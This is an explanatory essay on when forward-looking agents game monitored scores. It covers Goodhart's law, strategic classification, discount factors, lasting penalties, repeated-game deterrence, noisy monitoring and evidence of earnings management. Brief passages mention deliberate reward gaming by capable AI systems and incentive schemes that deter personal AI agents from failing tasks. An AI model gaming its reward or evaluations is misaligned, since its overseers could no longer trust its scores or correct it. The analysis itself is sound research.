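# When a Forward-Looking Agent Games a Monitored Score

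## What does it mean to game a monitored score, and why does the future matter?

Gaming a monitored score means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. Lenders, schools, regulators and company boards reward people for reaching a certain score because they can rarely observe what they care about directly, so they all have to deal with gaming. Most of them also assess the same people more than once. What someone does to pass this year can change what they face next year, in which case whether gaming is worthwhile depends on more than this year's reward.

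Suppose a company is about to finish the year with a loss of 2 million, and the board pays the manager a bonus if reported profit is zero or more. Some customers have already agreed to buy in January. The manager can record those sales in December, raising reported profit by 2 million and earning the bonus, even though the company has made no additional sales.

The board sees only the reported profit, which is the score, z. The profit the company really earned, here −2, is its true quality, x. The threshold, T, is zero, and the bonus is the reward, b. Booking January's sales early is gaming because it raises z without changing x. The manager could instead have made an improvement, such as closing a wasteful depot or finding new customers, which would have raised x and therefore z. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, make the same distinction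 between cheating to pass an exam and studying hard for it.

Gaming is not free. It takes favours from customers and some creative paperwork, at a cost of k for each million. Improvement costs m for each million, and m is usually higher than k. If the bonus is worth 10 to the manager, with k = 1 and m = 3, then gaming up to the threshold costs 2 and leaves an immediate net gain of

G = b − k(T − x) = 10 − 1 × 2 = 8.

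Improvement would cost 6 and leave only 4.

### Goodhart's law and its two readings

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It comes from a paper on British monetary policy that he wrote in 1975 in connection with a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volumes a year later, credits the paper with the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

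Neither sentence explains why the measure fails, and there are two quite different explanations.

On one reading, gaming a score involves no cheating. A group that owns a thousand companies might promote the managers of the ten with the highest profits. Some of those managers are very good, but others were lucky, and the stricter the selection, the more luck there is among the winners. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this effect for a score that equals true quality plus a random error. The result depends on how often the error is very large. If the error follows a normal bell curve, the correlation between score and true quality among the top scorers goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If huge errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality itself), the correlation among the top scorers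 turns negative, and stricter selection does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even a score that correlates at 0.9 with its goal can become counterproductive once the selector keeps fewer than about half the candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on true quality and give an example in which true quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises. They note that their settings contain no adversarial player.

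On the other reading, someone deliberately manipulates the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways the law can operate and calls this one adversarial, because an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. The manager fits a subtype that the paper calls the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The reward gives the agent a stake in the metric, and the agent then finds a way to move it that the regulator did not anticipate.

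Goodhart has since worked on this version too. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study people who know the formula that will score them and can alter its inputs at a known cost. A statistician who foresees the inflation can subtract it from everyone's score and predict as well as before. Everyone still manipulates their inputs and bears the cost, because anyone who stopped would have the expected inflation subtracted from a score they hadn't inflated.

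Deliberate gaming differs from random error because it responds to incentives. A manager weighs the benefits of inflating a score against the drawbacks, so the inflation can grow when the board doubles the bonus and shrink when the auditor visits more often, while random error stays the same. This requires no malice, only an agent that knows roughly how the score works and chooses accordingly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between proxy and true quality as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends, and a manager can indeed game only a score that leaves room for gaming. Deliberate gaming by AI systems still looked remote in 2022, when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded it on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak for it, and warned that the results might break down for more capable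 ones. From here on, we focus on deliberate gaming.

### The cheapest way across the line

Machine-learning researchers study deliberate manipulation under the name of strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well, and so might count books when deciding whom to admit. Because books are cheap, parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

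Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some inputs and rejects others. Contestant, who knows the rule, may then change the input at a cost. Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, a difference of 2, so it changes a rejected input only if it can get that input accepted at a cost below 2.

The same reasoning, with b in place of 2, determines what the manager does. If x is already at or above T, the manager has nothing to gain by moving. If x is below T, moving only part of the way is wasteful because the board pays no bonus for a smaller loss, and moving past T adds cost without adding reward. So the manager either stays put or moves exactly to the threshold. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves this for any rational agent with perfect information. Moving is worthwhile if k(T −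 x) is less than b, that is, if the shortfall is smaller than b/k, which here is 10 million. If many managers reasoned this way, reported profits would cluster at or just above zero, a pattern that accounting researchers have looked for.

So far the manager has had only one kind of action available. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent two. A loan applicant might shuffle spending between credit cards, which changes only the credit score, or take a course in managing money, which also makes default less likely. The bank sees the resulting figures but not how the applicant achieved them. The agent picks the lowest-cost action that wins acceptance, provided the cost is less than the value of acceptance. The manager therefore games at a cost of 2 rather than improving at a cost of 6, because the extra 4 would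 bring no further reward from the board.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, call this the most significant result of the one-shot literature. It implies that as long as cheating is easier than honest effort, a single test cannot induce honest effort without outside help such as a subsidy. The result depends on the assumption that a unit of either action moves the score by the same amount and with certainty. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) instead models both actions as uncertain, with improvement the more effective of the two. In that model, some agents choose improvement if it is easy enough, but when it is very hard, everyone who acts at all manipulates.

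If the board knows b and k, it can raise the threshold from zero to 10 million, so that only managers whose true profit is at least zero will find it worthwhile to reach. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that this shift classifies everyone correctly but gives up the chance to encourage anyone to improve. It also pushes deserving managers to cheat, since a manager with a true profit of 3 million now has to invent another 7 million to collect a bonus that the true profit already justifies.

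Recording sales early also affects the manager's later years. The first 2 million of the new year's sales are already in last year's books, and an auditor may find the early entries and watch the company more closely for years afterwards. The discussion so far leaves out these effects because it treats the test as happening only once. The agents in Hennessy and Goodhart's model even live for a single period.

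### What the discount factor stands for

To weigh January against December, the manager needs a rate of exchange between rounds. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for each round of delay. Ten units three rounds away, at δ = 0.9, are worth

10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.29

now. At δ = 0.5 they are worth 1.25. A myopic agent, with δ = 0, gives them no weight at all, and for such an agent the one-shot result is the whole story. Small differences in δ matter a good deal when rewards recur: 10 units in every round, starting now and never stopping, are worth 10/(1 − δ), which is 20 at δ = 0.5, 100 at δ = 0.9 and 200 at δ = 0.95.

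Economists usually take δ to describe a preference for the present. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the standard form to the economist Koopmans, who derived it in 1960 by assuming that people prefer the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards and care about the length of a delay, not the calendar date. Many people are less consistent and give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Such a manager might resolve in June to keep honest books, then abandon that plan in December. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that these reversals arise when the relative weight of two dates depends on when a person evaluates them, which does not happen with a constant δ.

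δ can also mean the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a manager is not at all impatient but has a one in ten chance each year of leaving the company for unrelated reasons. The probability of still being there in three years is 0.9³, or 0.729, so a reward of 10 at that date has an expected value of 7.29 today, the same figure as before. This follows from a general identity, which *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) sets out. If a process stops with probability 1 − δ in every round, the expected total of undiscounted rewards up to the stop equals the discounted total of a process that never stops. A manager close to retirement therefore has a low δ, even if they are patient by temperament. If a manager is both impatient and uncertain of staying, the two factors multiply, so 0.95 for impatience and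 0.9 for tenure give a δ of 0.855.

Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant δ may be inaccurate when the ending depends on what the agent does. If the board dismisses managers whom it catches gaming, only managers who game face that risk of dismissal. The risk therefore belongs in the account as a separate penalty with its own probability, rather than in δ.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, engineers often choose δ themselves. Even when nothing about a task makes later rewards worth less, they may set δ below 1 because an endless sum of rewards can otherwise be infinite, and because discounting helps the successive estimates in training settle on a single answer. A δ chosen for these reasons determines which behaviour the training favours, but it does not by itself show how much weight the trained system will give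 to later rounds.

A change in δ need not change behaviour, whatever δ stands for. Dewanto and Gallagher report a 1966 result by Smallwood for problems with finitely many states and actions. The range of δ divides into finitely many intervals, and the same course of action stays best throughout each one. An agent that grows steadily more patient therefore keeps to one course of action for a while and then switches. The critical discount factor, δ*, is the value of δ at which gaming and honesty are equally good for the agent.

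### Gain now or gain later

Which way the agent switches depends on the order in which gain and loss arrive. Let the manager gain 8 now by booking sales early, and lose 10 three years later, when an auditor forces the company to correct its accounts. At δ = 0.9 the loss weighs 7.29, and gaming comes out ahead by 0.71. At δ = 0.95 the loss weighs 8.57, and gaming comes out behind by 0.57. The critical discount factor is about 0.93, and a manager more patient than that keeps honest books. (A loss that recurs year after year calls for a longer sum, but it pulls in the same direction.)

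Suppose a student cheats to get into an advanced class. The effort and worry amount to an immediate loss of 8, and the better teaching brings a benefit of 10 three years later. The calculation is the manager's with the signs reversed, so the student loses 0.71 by cheating at δ = 0.9 and gains 0.57 at δ = 0.95. Unlike the manager, the student cheats when δ is above 0.93. Huang and colleagues include a benefit of this sort in their model, where a higher level raises an agent's true quality even if the agent reached that level by gaming.

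Whether patient agents game less therefore depends on when the gains and losses arrive. Patience discourages gaming that brings gains now and losses later, and encourages gaming with the reverse timing. Much real gaming brings both gains and losses now and later, so we have to discount each one before adding them up.

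## When does the gain from gaming outweigh a lasting penalty?

In the earlier example, the manager's loss came all at once, three years after the gaming. More often, a manager whom the auditor catches faces a series of losses. The auditor comes back the next year and the year after, the bank asks for monthly figures, and the board stops trusting what the manager says. The losses eventually end, but nobody can predict when.

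A small model captures this. It is a worked illustration and not a published result, although parts of it match published models closely.

### Adding up the penalty

Suppose the company has grown, and the board now pays the bonus if reported profit reaches 100 million. True profit is 98 million. The bonus is still worth 10 to the manager, but booking sales early has become harder and costs 2 for each million. The immediate net gain is

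G = b − k(T − x) = 10 − 2 × (100 − 98) = 6.

If the manager games, the auditor finds the early entries with probability q = 0.5. The penalty then costs the manager L = 4 a year, starting the following year. Each year, it continues into the next with probability s = 0.8, so it lasts 1/(1 − s) = 5 years on average. An honest manager misses the bonus, gets zero and is never penalised.

The first penalised year is one year away, so it weighs δL today. The second weighs δ²sL, because it is two years away and happens only if the penalty continues. The third weighs δ³s²L, and so on. Each term is δs times the one before, which makes the whole sum δL/(1 − δs). The manager faces it only with probability q, so gaming pays when

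G > qδL/(1 − δs).

At δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.6/0.36 = 4.44, which is less than 6, so the manager games. If δ rises to 0.95 while the bonus, the auditor and the accounts stay the same, the right-hand side is 1.9/0.24 = 7.92, which is more than 6, so the manager keeps honest books.

Most of the deterrence comes from the penalty's persistence. If s were 0, the penalty would last a single year and its expected weight would be qδL, or 2δ, which is 1.6 for the less patient manager and 1.9 for the more patient one. This weight can never reach 6, so a loss of 4 would deter no one.

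### The critical discount factor

Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving for δ gives the critical discount factor:

δ* = G/(qL + sG) = 6/(2 + 4.8) ≈ 0.88.

A manager with a lower δ games, and one with a higher δ does not.

The formula can also give a value of 1 or more, in which case no discount factor below 1 deters gaming. This happens when

qL ≤ (1 − s)G.

Dividing both sides by 1 − s shows why. The left side becomes qL/(1 − s), which is the manager's total expected loss without discounting. If that total is no bigger than G, discounting can only make it smaller. In the example, the total is 10 and G is 6. With q and L unchanged, s has to exceed two thirds for even a very patient manager to stay honest, which means the penalty has to last more than three years on average. A board that wanted to deter gaming with a one-year penalty would need to raise L from 4 to more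 than 12.

### The gaming band

So far the manager has been exactly 2 million short. Solving the inequality for the shortfall instead shows which managers game:

T − x < (b − qδL/(1 − δs))/k.

The right-hand side is the width of the gaming band, the range of true quality just below the threshold where gaming is worthwhile. Without a penalty, the width would be b/k, or 5 million here, as in the one-shot case. The penalty narrows the band because it offsets part of the bonus, leaving less to cover the cost of gaming.

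| δ | Expected penalty | Width of the band (millions) | A manager 2 million short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | games |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 4.17 | games |
| 0.8 | 4.44 | 2.78 | games |
| 0.95 | 7.92 | 1.04 | stays honest |
| 0.99 | 9.52 | 0.24 | stays honest |

As managers become more patient, those with the largest shortfalls in the band stop gaming first. They pay the most to game and keep the least of the bonus, so even a modest penalty deters them. A manager only half a million short has a G of 9 and a δ* of about 0.98, so nearly everyone in that position games.

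The threshold does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so changing it moves the band without changing its width. If the board raises the threshold from 100 to 105 million and changes nothing else, the band for managers with δ = 0.8 moves from 97.2–100 to 102.2–105 and stays 2.78 million wide, but it covers different managers. If 40 managers have true profits in the lower range and 12 in the upper one, the number who game falls from 40 to 12, although no manager has become more honest. If more managers had true profits in the upper range than in the lower one, the same reform would increase gaming.

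### Gaming year after year

A manager who finds gaming worthwhile this year will probably face the same choice next year. Repeated gaming might seem to need its own calculation, especially since a manager loses both L and the chance to game while under penalty.

Consider a manager who games in every year in which there is no penalty in force, and who cannot game while penalised. Call the discounted value of this plan V_clean when the manager starts the year clean and V_pen when the year starts under penalty. Each value is this year's payoff plus the discounted value of whichever state comes next:

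V_clean = G + δ[q·V_pen + (1 − q)·V_clean]

V_pen = −L + δ[s·V_pen + (1 − s)·V_clean]

Solving the second equation for V_pen and putting the result into the first gives

V_clean = [G(1 − δs) − qδL] / [(1 − δ)(1 − δs + δq)].

Staying honest forever is worth zero, so habitual gaming is better if V_clean is positive. The denominator of V_clean is always positive, and the numerator is positive exactly when G > qδL/(1 − δs). This is the same condition as for a single act of gaming.

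The value of a single act of gaming and the value of the habit differ in size but always have the same sign. At δ = 0.8, one act is worth 6 − 4.44 = 1.56, while the habit is worth 3.68. At δ = 0.95, one act loses 1.92 and the habit loses 12.87. Missing the chance to game during a penalty hurts the manager only if gaming was worthwhile, so it can reduce the habit's value but cannot turn a gain into a loss.

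The general reason for this is what game theorists call the one-shot deviation principle. If any other plan beats a given one, then so does some plan that departs from it once and then returns to it. Ali (2011) proves this in *Notes for Economics 200c* for repeated games in which everyone sees what everyone has done. Suppose some complicated departure leaves the agent better off. Because distant payoffs count for little, a version that returns to the original plan after a limited number of rounds must also leave the agent better off. The last step that departs from the original plan is either a gain by itself or can be dropped without loss. If it is dropped, the same reasoning applies to the step before, so the agent must eventually reach a single step that is a gain by itself. The argument also applies to the manager, who is in effect the only player. If one act of gaming does not leave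 the manager better off, then neither does gaming every second year or gaming until the first penalty and then reforming.

This assumes that every clean year is alike. The shortfall must be the same each time, but a manager who has borrowed January's sales starts the new year behind. The manager must also be as likely to be caught the tenth time as the first, and the penalty must be the same. In practice, regulators often watch repeat offenders more closely, and some penalties have less effect when repeated. The model also assumes that the auditor never penalises an honest manager.

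The penalty's deterrent effect depends on the assumption that a penalised manager cannot game. If the manager could keep gaming under penalty without risking anything worse, each penalised year would bring 6 − 4 = 2, which is more than the zero from an honest year, so the threat of the penalty would not deter gaming.

### A relative from labour economics

The closest published relative of these two equations concerns workers who shirk. In Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, a worker can save effort by shirking, but the employer may notice and fire the worker, who then spends some time unemployed before finding another job. Employment plays the part of the clean state and unemployment that of the penalised one. Rearranged, their condition for a worker not to shirk is

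effort saved ≤ q × (loss while unemployed) / (discount rate + job-finding rate + quit rate),

with all the quantities measured per unit of time. The quit rate covers workers who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to shirking.

The manager's penalty has the same form. Let r be the discount rate, 1/δ − 1, which is about 5% when δ = 0.95. Then

qδL/(1 − δs) = qL/(r + 1 − s).

The chance of leaving the penalised state is 1 − s, which is like the job-finding rate for an unemployed worker. This chance and the manager's discount rate are added together in the denominator, so if the board becomes five percentage points more likely to lift the penalty each year, deterrence falls exactly as much as if the discount rate had risen by five points.

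In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the employer does not control how much dismissal hurts a worker. If fired workers could immediately find equally good jobs, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, and everyone would shirk. Employers therefore raise wages to make their jobs worth keeping. This reduces the number of workers they hire, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal hurt. Unemployment benefits reduce that harm, so employers have to pay still more. The manager's board may be in a similar position. If rival companies hire managers without asking why they left their last jobs, L and s are small even if the board wants them to be large.

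### When gaming also brings a lasting benefit

Reaching the target may do more for the manager than earn one bonus. Suppose it also brings a pay rise worth B a year from the following year onwards, whether or not the auditor finds anything. If the rise lasts as long as the penalty typically does, continuing each year with the same probability s, gaming is worth

G + δ(B − qL)/(1 − δs).

The factor δ/(1 − δs) grows with δ, so the effect of patience depends on the sign of B − qL. Patience discourages gaming, as before, if the expected yearly penalty is larger than the yearly benefit, and encourages it if the benefit is larger.

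In the example, qL is 2. With B = 3, a manager who is 2 million short games at any discount factor. For a manager who is 6 million short, reaching the threshold costs 12 and the bonus is 10, so G is −2 and a myopic manager stays honest. A manager with δ above 0.77 games anyway, because the value of later years outweighs the immediate loss. At δ = 0.95, the later years are worth 3.96, which leaves the manager 1.96 ahead.

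There can be two critical discount factors instead of one when the benefit and the penalty last for different lengths of time. Suppose the manager who is 2 million short receives a permanent rise of 0.05 a year, with the penalty as before. The manager now games if δ is below about 0.90, stays honest between 0.90 and 0.985, and games again above that. In the middle range, the penalty weighs heavily and the small rise adds little. But the penalty's expected weight can never exceed 10, whereas the value of a permanent rise grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Making an honest manager more patient can therefore lead that manager to game.

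### Permanent punishment

Theorists of repeated games usually start with a harsher penalty than the auditor's. Everyone sees a violation at once, and the punishment never ends. Setting q = 1 and s = 1 in the formula gives

δ* = G/(G + L),

or 0.6 with the manager's numbers. If the penalty is still permanent but the auditor catches only half of all gaming, δ* rises to 0.75. If detection is certain but s is 0.8, it is 0.68. With both weaknesses together it returns to 0.88.

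*A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, derives the same bound for players who have agreed to cooperate. Under grim trigger, the players cooperate until someone breaks the agreement, then permanently play as they would in a one-off game. The most a player can gain by breaking the agreement replaces G, and the least a player loses per round of punishment replaces L. In the paper's example of a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 10. Defecting gains 7 once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation needs a δ of at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

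With enough patience, such players can sustain any outcome that each of them prefers to the one-off equilibrium. These results are called folk theorems, and they depend on the threat being credible. Grim trigger is credible because, once the others have stopped cooperating, no player gains by being the only one to start again. A board's threat to distrust a manager forever is not credible in this way, because after a few years the board may well find that the extra audits cost more than they are worth. A manager who expects this will put s well below 1.

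The detection probability raises a similar problem, since a monitor can change how hard it looks. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who keeps a worker on probation and decides from moment to moment how intensively to test. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost. If the tests are too intensive, the bad worker finds imitation worthwhile and the employer learns nothing, which limits how much the employer can usefully test. Cetemen and Dilmé find that an employer who cannot commit to a plan tests less and less intensively as probation goes on, until the employer is confident enough that a lack of news no longer changes their belief about the worker. An employer who can commit keeps the test constant, even when almost certain what the worker is like. A fixed q therefore suits a monitor that has committed to a plan better than one that decides afresh each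 year.

### When the auditor can be wrong

Honest accounts sometimes look suspicious too. Suppose the auditor penalises an honest manager with probability f in any clean year, while a manager who games still faces q = 0.5. This weakens deterrence in two ways. Gaming now raises the risk of a penalty only by q − f, and a clean record is worth less because the manager may lose it anyway. The expected cost of gaming falls to

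(q − f)L/(r + 1 − s + f).

This is Shapiro and Stiglitz's formula again, with false alarms in the place of job losses that have nothing to do with shirking.

A false-alarm rate of f = 0.05 raises the critical discount factor from 0.88 to 0.95. With f = 0.1, or an average of one false alarm in ten clean years, the expected cost of gaming stays below 5.33 however patient the manager is. A gain of G = 6 always exceeds that cost, so the penalty no longer deters the sufficiently patient managers it would deter if there were no false alarms.

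False alarms are easy to leave out by accident. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) applies the permanent-punishment bound to personal AI agents that keep their memory and permissions between tasks. The operator permanently withdraws the bonus after a verified failure. Su's derivation treats an agent that makes a full effort as if it never failed, but in the same model such an agent sometimes does fail and would then lose its future bonuses too. The bound therefore understates the patience required.

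One remedy is to wait for more evidence before punishing. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) analyses players who keep running a statistical test on one another's behaviour and punish permanently once the test rejects honesty. Its examples are company audits and doping controls in sport, where officials follow an athlete's blood values over several years. Waiting reduces false alarms but gives a cheat more time to profit. If detection takes τ rounds on average, the paper's condition for deterrence applies to δ^τ instead of δ. If deterrence requires δ ≥ 0.6 with immediate detection, it requires δ of at least about 0.95 when detection takes ten rounds, even before any allowance for false alarms.

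Capitaine and colleagues show that continuous testing can cap the chance of ever punishing an honest player, but their guarantee then covers only cheats who behave the same way every round. Testing in separate batches also works against cheats who vary their behaviour, but it loses that cap.

### How noise and impatience limit any scheme

A cleverer scheme might do better than any of these. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that holds for every equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy signals, whoever sees the signals and however the players respond to them:

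gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

The three quantities written in words are averages over the whole game, with less weight on later rounds. If the gain from gaming exceeds the right-hand side, no arrangement of rewards and punishments can keep the agent honest.

Detectability measures how differently the signals behave when the agent games. For each signal, take the difference between its probability under honesty and under gaming, and divide by its probability under honesty. Then square the result and average it over the signals that honest play produces. For an auditor who either raises an alarm or does not, this comes to

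(q − f)²/[f(1 − f)].

With q = 0.5 it is 1.78 if f is 0.1 and only 0.04 if f is 0.4.

Payoff variance is how much the agent's payoff per round fluctuates when everyone behaves as agreed. It appears in the bound because punishments must depend on the signals, which are noisy and vary even when the agent is honest. The scheme therefore sometimes punishes honest agents, but if it kept their payoffs constant, it would give them no reason to stay honest.

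As a rough illustration, suppose the manager could gain 6 by gaming in any year. With δ = 0.95 and f = 0.1, the bound requires an honest manager's yearly payoff to have a standard deviation of at least 1.03. This minimum rises to 2.25 if δ falls to 0.8, and to 6.7 if δ stays at 0.95 but f rises to 0.4. In the last case, the standard deviation would have to be larger than the gain from gaming.

Meeting the bound does not guarantee honesty. With f = 0.1, the five-year penalty puts honest managers under sanction in about a third of years over the long run. Their payoffs then have a standard deviation of nearly 1.9, well above the minimum, but they would still gain by gaming.

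The theorem does not cover the basic model without false alarms. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that any signal that can follow gaming can also follow honest play. When f is zero, a single alarm proves that the agent gamed the score, and the formula for detectability would divide by zero.

The proof first shows that if the agent gains nothing by gaming in a single round, its future payoff must vary enough with the signals, and must vary more when the signals are less informative. The second step adds up this required variation across rounds. Future payoffs can vary only if actual payoffs vary in some later round, so the total cannot exceed the variance of the agent's actual payoffs. The last step turns the round-by-round inequality into one about averages.

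Averaging across rounds also explains why Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on incentives grows only with the square root of the future's total weight, δ/(1 − δ). A scheme can create a very strong incentive in one round by making much of the future depend on that round, but this leaves less of the future to motivate the agent in other rounds. As δ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the future's weight rises from 9 to 99, but the bound rises only about 3.3 times. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), so the same change raised them tenfold.

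Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's payoff is 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If signals of each player's action are correct 60% of the time, the players' average payoff cannot exceed 0.7 when the discount factor δ is 0.8, or 0.87 when δ is 0.9. If the signals are correct 90% of the time, the limit at δ = 0.8 rises to 0.99, so better monitoring can make up for a good deal of impatience.

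When the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is small enough, players behave almost as they would in a one-off game. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that if everyone sees the same signals, each player's signal is independent of the others' and no signal is too rare, then a large enough ratio can sustain almost any outcome that all the players prefer to the one-off equilibrium. The gap between the two thresholds is wide, however. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with very frequent moves, the ratio must be at least 2 for both players to reach an average payoff of 0.9, but the proof guarantees that payoff only when the ratio is about 340.

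Checking more often does not necessarily help, because the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ may stay the same. If the board moves from yearly to monthly reviews, the next review comes sooner, so the manager's δ per review is closer to 1. But each review now draws on one month of sales figures instead of twelve, which gives the board less evidence about whether the manager is gaming. When information arrives in a steady, noisy stream, detectability and 1 − δ shrink at about the same rate. To strengthen the manager's incentives, the board needs better evidence from each month of sales.

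## Which agents game, and how far from the threshold are they?

A manager who counts January's sales in December will have fewer sales to count next year, even if no auditor notices. This makes company earnings a good place to study gaming that hurts the agent later, and decades of published results are available.

Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, model the choice over two years. In the first year, an executive sees the company's true profit, x₁, and reports

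z₁ = x₁ + a,

where a is the amount shifted. A positive a borrows profit from next year, and a negative a saves profit for it. In the second year the accounts settle up:

z₂ = x₂ − c(a).

The cost of borrowing, c(a), rises faster and faster because the executive uses the cheapest methods first. In the paper's example, c(a) = e^a − 1. Borrowing 1 million costs 1.72 million next year, and borrowing 2 million costs 6.39 million. Saving also loses money, since 1 million held back this year adds only 0.63 million next year.

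The executive earns 1 for each million of reported profit, plus a bonus of b = 10 in any year when reported profit meets or exceeds a target. The target is zero in the first year and the first year's reported profit in the second. True profit varies independently from year to year, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 million. The executive leaves after the second year and, in this first version, does not discount future pay.

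### Borrowing, saving and holding back

Suppose true profit is 2 million below the target. Borrowing 2 million secures the bonus but reduces total profit over the two years by 4.39 million. It also leaves only a 26% chance of a second bonus, because the company will need a true profit of 6.39 million next year just to match this year's zero. On top of what the true profit earns anyway, the executive can expect the first bonus, minus the lost profit, plus the expected value of the second bonus, which is 10 − 4.39 + 2.61 = 8.22.

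The executive could instead give up this year's bonus. The best way to do so is to report less than the true profit and save 0.79 million for next year. This adds to next year's profit and lowers next year's target, so the chance of a bonus next year rises to 63%. This plan is worth 6.06, less than the 8.22 from borrowing, so the executive borrows.

With a shortfall of 2.3 million, borrowing is worth 5.17 and giving up is worth 6.18. Giving up becomes the better choice at a shortfall of about 2.2 million. Accountants call deliberately making a bad year worse "taking a big bath".

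An executive above the target has no reason to borrow profit from next year. But holding some profit back helps with next year's bonus, unless this year was so good that next year's target is nearly out of reach.

| True profit (millions) | Amount shifted | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.45 | −10.45 |
| −2.3 | −0.78 | −3.08 |
| −2 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.54 | 9.46 |
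| 20 | −0.11 | 19.89 |

Every executive with a true profit between about −2.2 million and 0.8 million reports exactly zero, and nobody reports a figure between about −3 million and zero. The gaming band runs from −2.2 million to zero. Its width here depends on a cost that is certain and rising, rather than on the risk of a penalty.

Real executives do not know their profits this precisely. Degeorge and colleagues simulated 20,000 results for executives whose estimates were typically off by about 1 million. The empty range became a dip, and the spike at zero became a hump slightly above zero because the executives borrowed a little extra to be safe.

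Patience narrows this band too. In the same example, the changeover comes at a shortfall of about 2.5 million if δ is 0.8 and about 3 million if δ is 0.5. Degeorge and colleagues also find that executives who discount the future more heavily borrow to cover larger shortfalls (they write "discount factor", but their argument requires the discount rate). But patience increases the amount of profit an executive hides to save for later. Just beyond the changeover, an executive who gives up on the bonus saves 0.79 million if δ is 1, 0.46 million if δ is 0.8, and nothing if δ is 0.5.

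A short tenure again works like a low δ. An executive who expects to leave next year will bear little of the cost of borrowing from future profits, while shareholders own all of those profits. Degeorge and colleagues see this as a major reason for paying executives in stock options, which extend their horizon. New executives often do the reverse, moving costs into their first year and blaming the poor result on their predecessors.

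The band also widens if the bonus grows relative to the pay for each million of profit. It widens too if next year's profit becomes harder to predict, because the borrowed amount is then less likely to determine whether the company meets next year's target.

### Jumps in reported earnings

Nobody outside a company can see a, but if executives behave like this, unusually few companies should report results just below a threshold and unusually many just above it. Degeorge and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 100,000 observations of quarterly earnings per share from 5,387 American companies between 1974 and 1996. They examined three thresholds: making a profit of at least one cent a share, matching the same quarter of the previous year, and meeting the average of analysts' forecasts.

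These thresholds can matter even if few people care about them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one board in four would fire the executive over a small loss, and the other boards would do nothing. An executive who does not know which kind of board they have faces a 10% chance of dismissal, which may be reason enough to avoid the loss.

To test for a jump, the researchers compared the rise in the number of companies at the threshold with the changes at nearby points. The table gives the difference, measured in standard deviations. No nearby point reached 2.

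| Threshold | Size of the jump | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Same quarter last year | 6.61 | Only among companies that made a profit |
| Analysts' forecast | 5.63 | Only among companies that met both other thresholds |
| Profit of one cent a share | 4.36 | Whether or not the company met the other two |

For the last column, Degeorge and colleagues looked at each threshold separately among companies that met or missed another one. They rank making a profit first, matching last year second and meeting the forecast third. The size of the jump gives a different order because it measures how abrupt the change is, not how much executives care about the threshold.

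It also doesn't give the share of companies that game. *Can Earnings Manipulation Create Value* cites Burgstahler and Dichev, who studied similar jumps in 1997 and estimated that share at 30% to 44% of the companies that would otherwise have reported a small loss.

If companies that just matched or beat the previous year's earnings did so by borrowing from future earnings, they should do worse the next year than companies that just missed. Degeorge and colleagues grouped companies by the change in their annual earnings per share. Those that had matched the previous year or beaten it by up to 4 cents improved by a median of 8 cents the following year, while those that had missed by 1 to 5 cents improved by 13 cents. The difference is highly significant and hard to explain if the two groups are alike.

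The comparison with companies that beat the previous year more comfortably is weaker. Companies that had beaten it by 5 to 9 cents improved by a median of 9 cents, compared with 8 cents for those that had just beaten it. The paper's text describes this difference as significant, but its test shows that it is not (p = 0.44). The results for the profit threshold show the same pattern. The evidence therefore depends on the comparison with companies that just missed. Some of those companies may have done well the next year because they had saved profit for it, as executives beyond the changeover do in the model. That would also be gaming, but it would mean that companies that had just beaten the previous year borrowed less than the comparison suggests.

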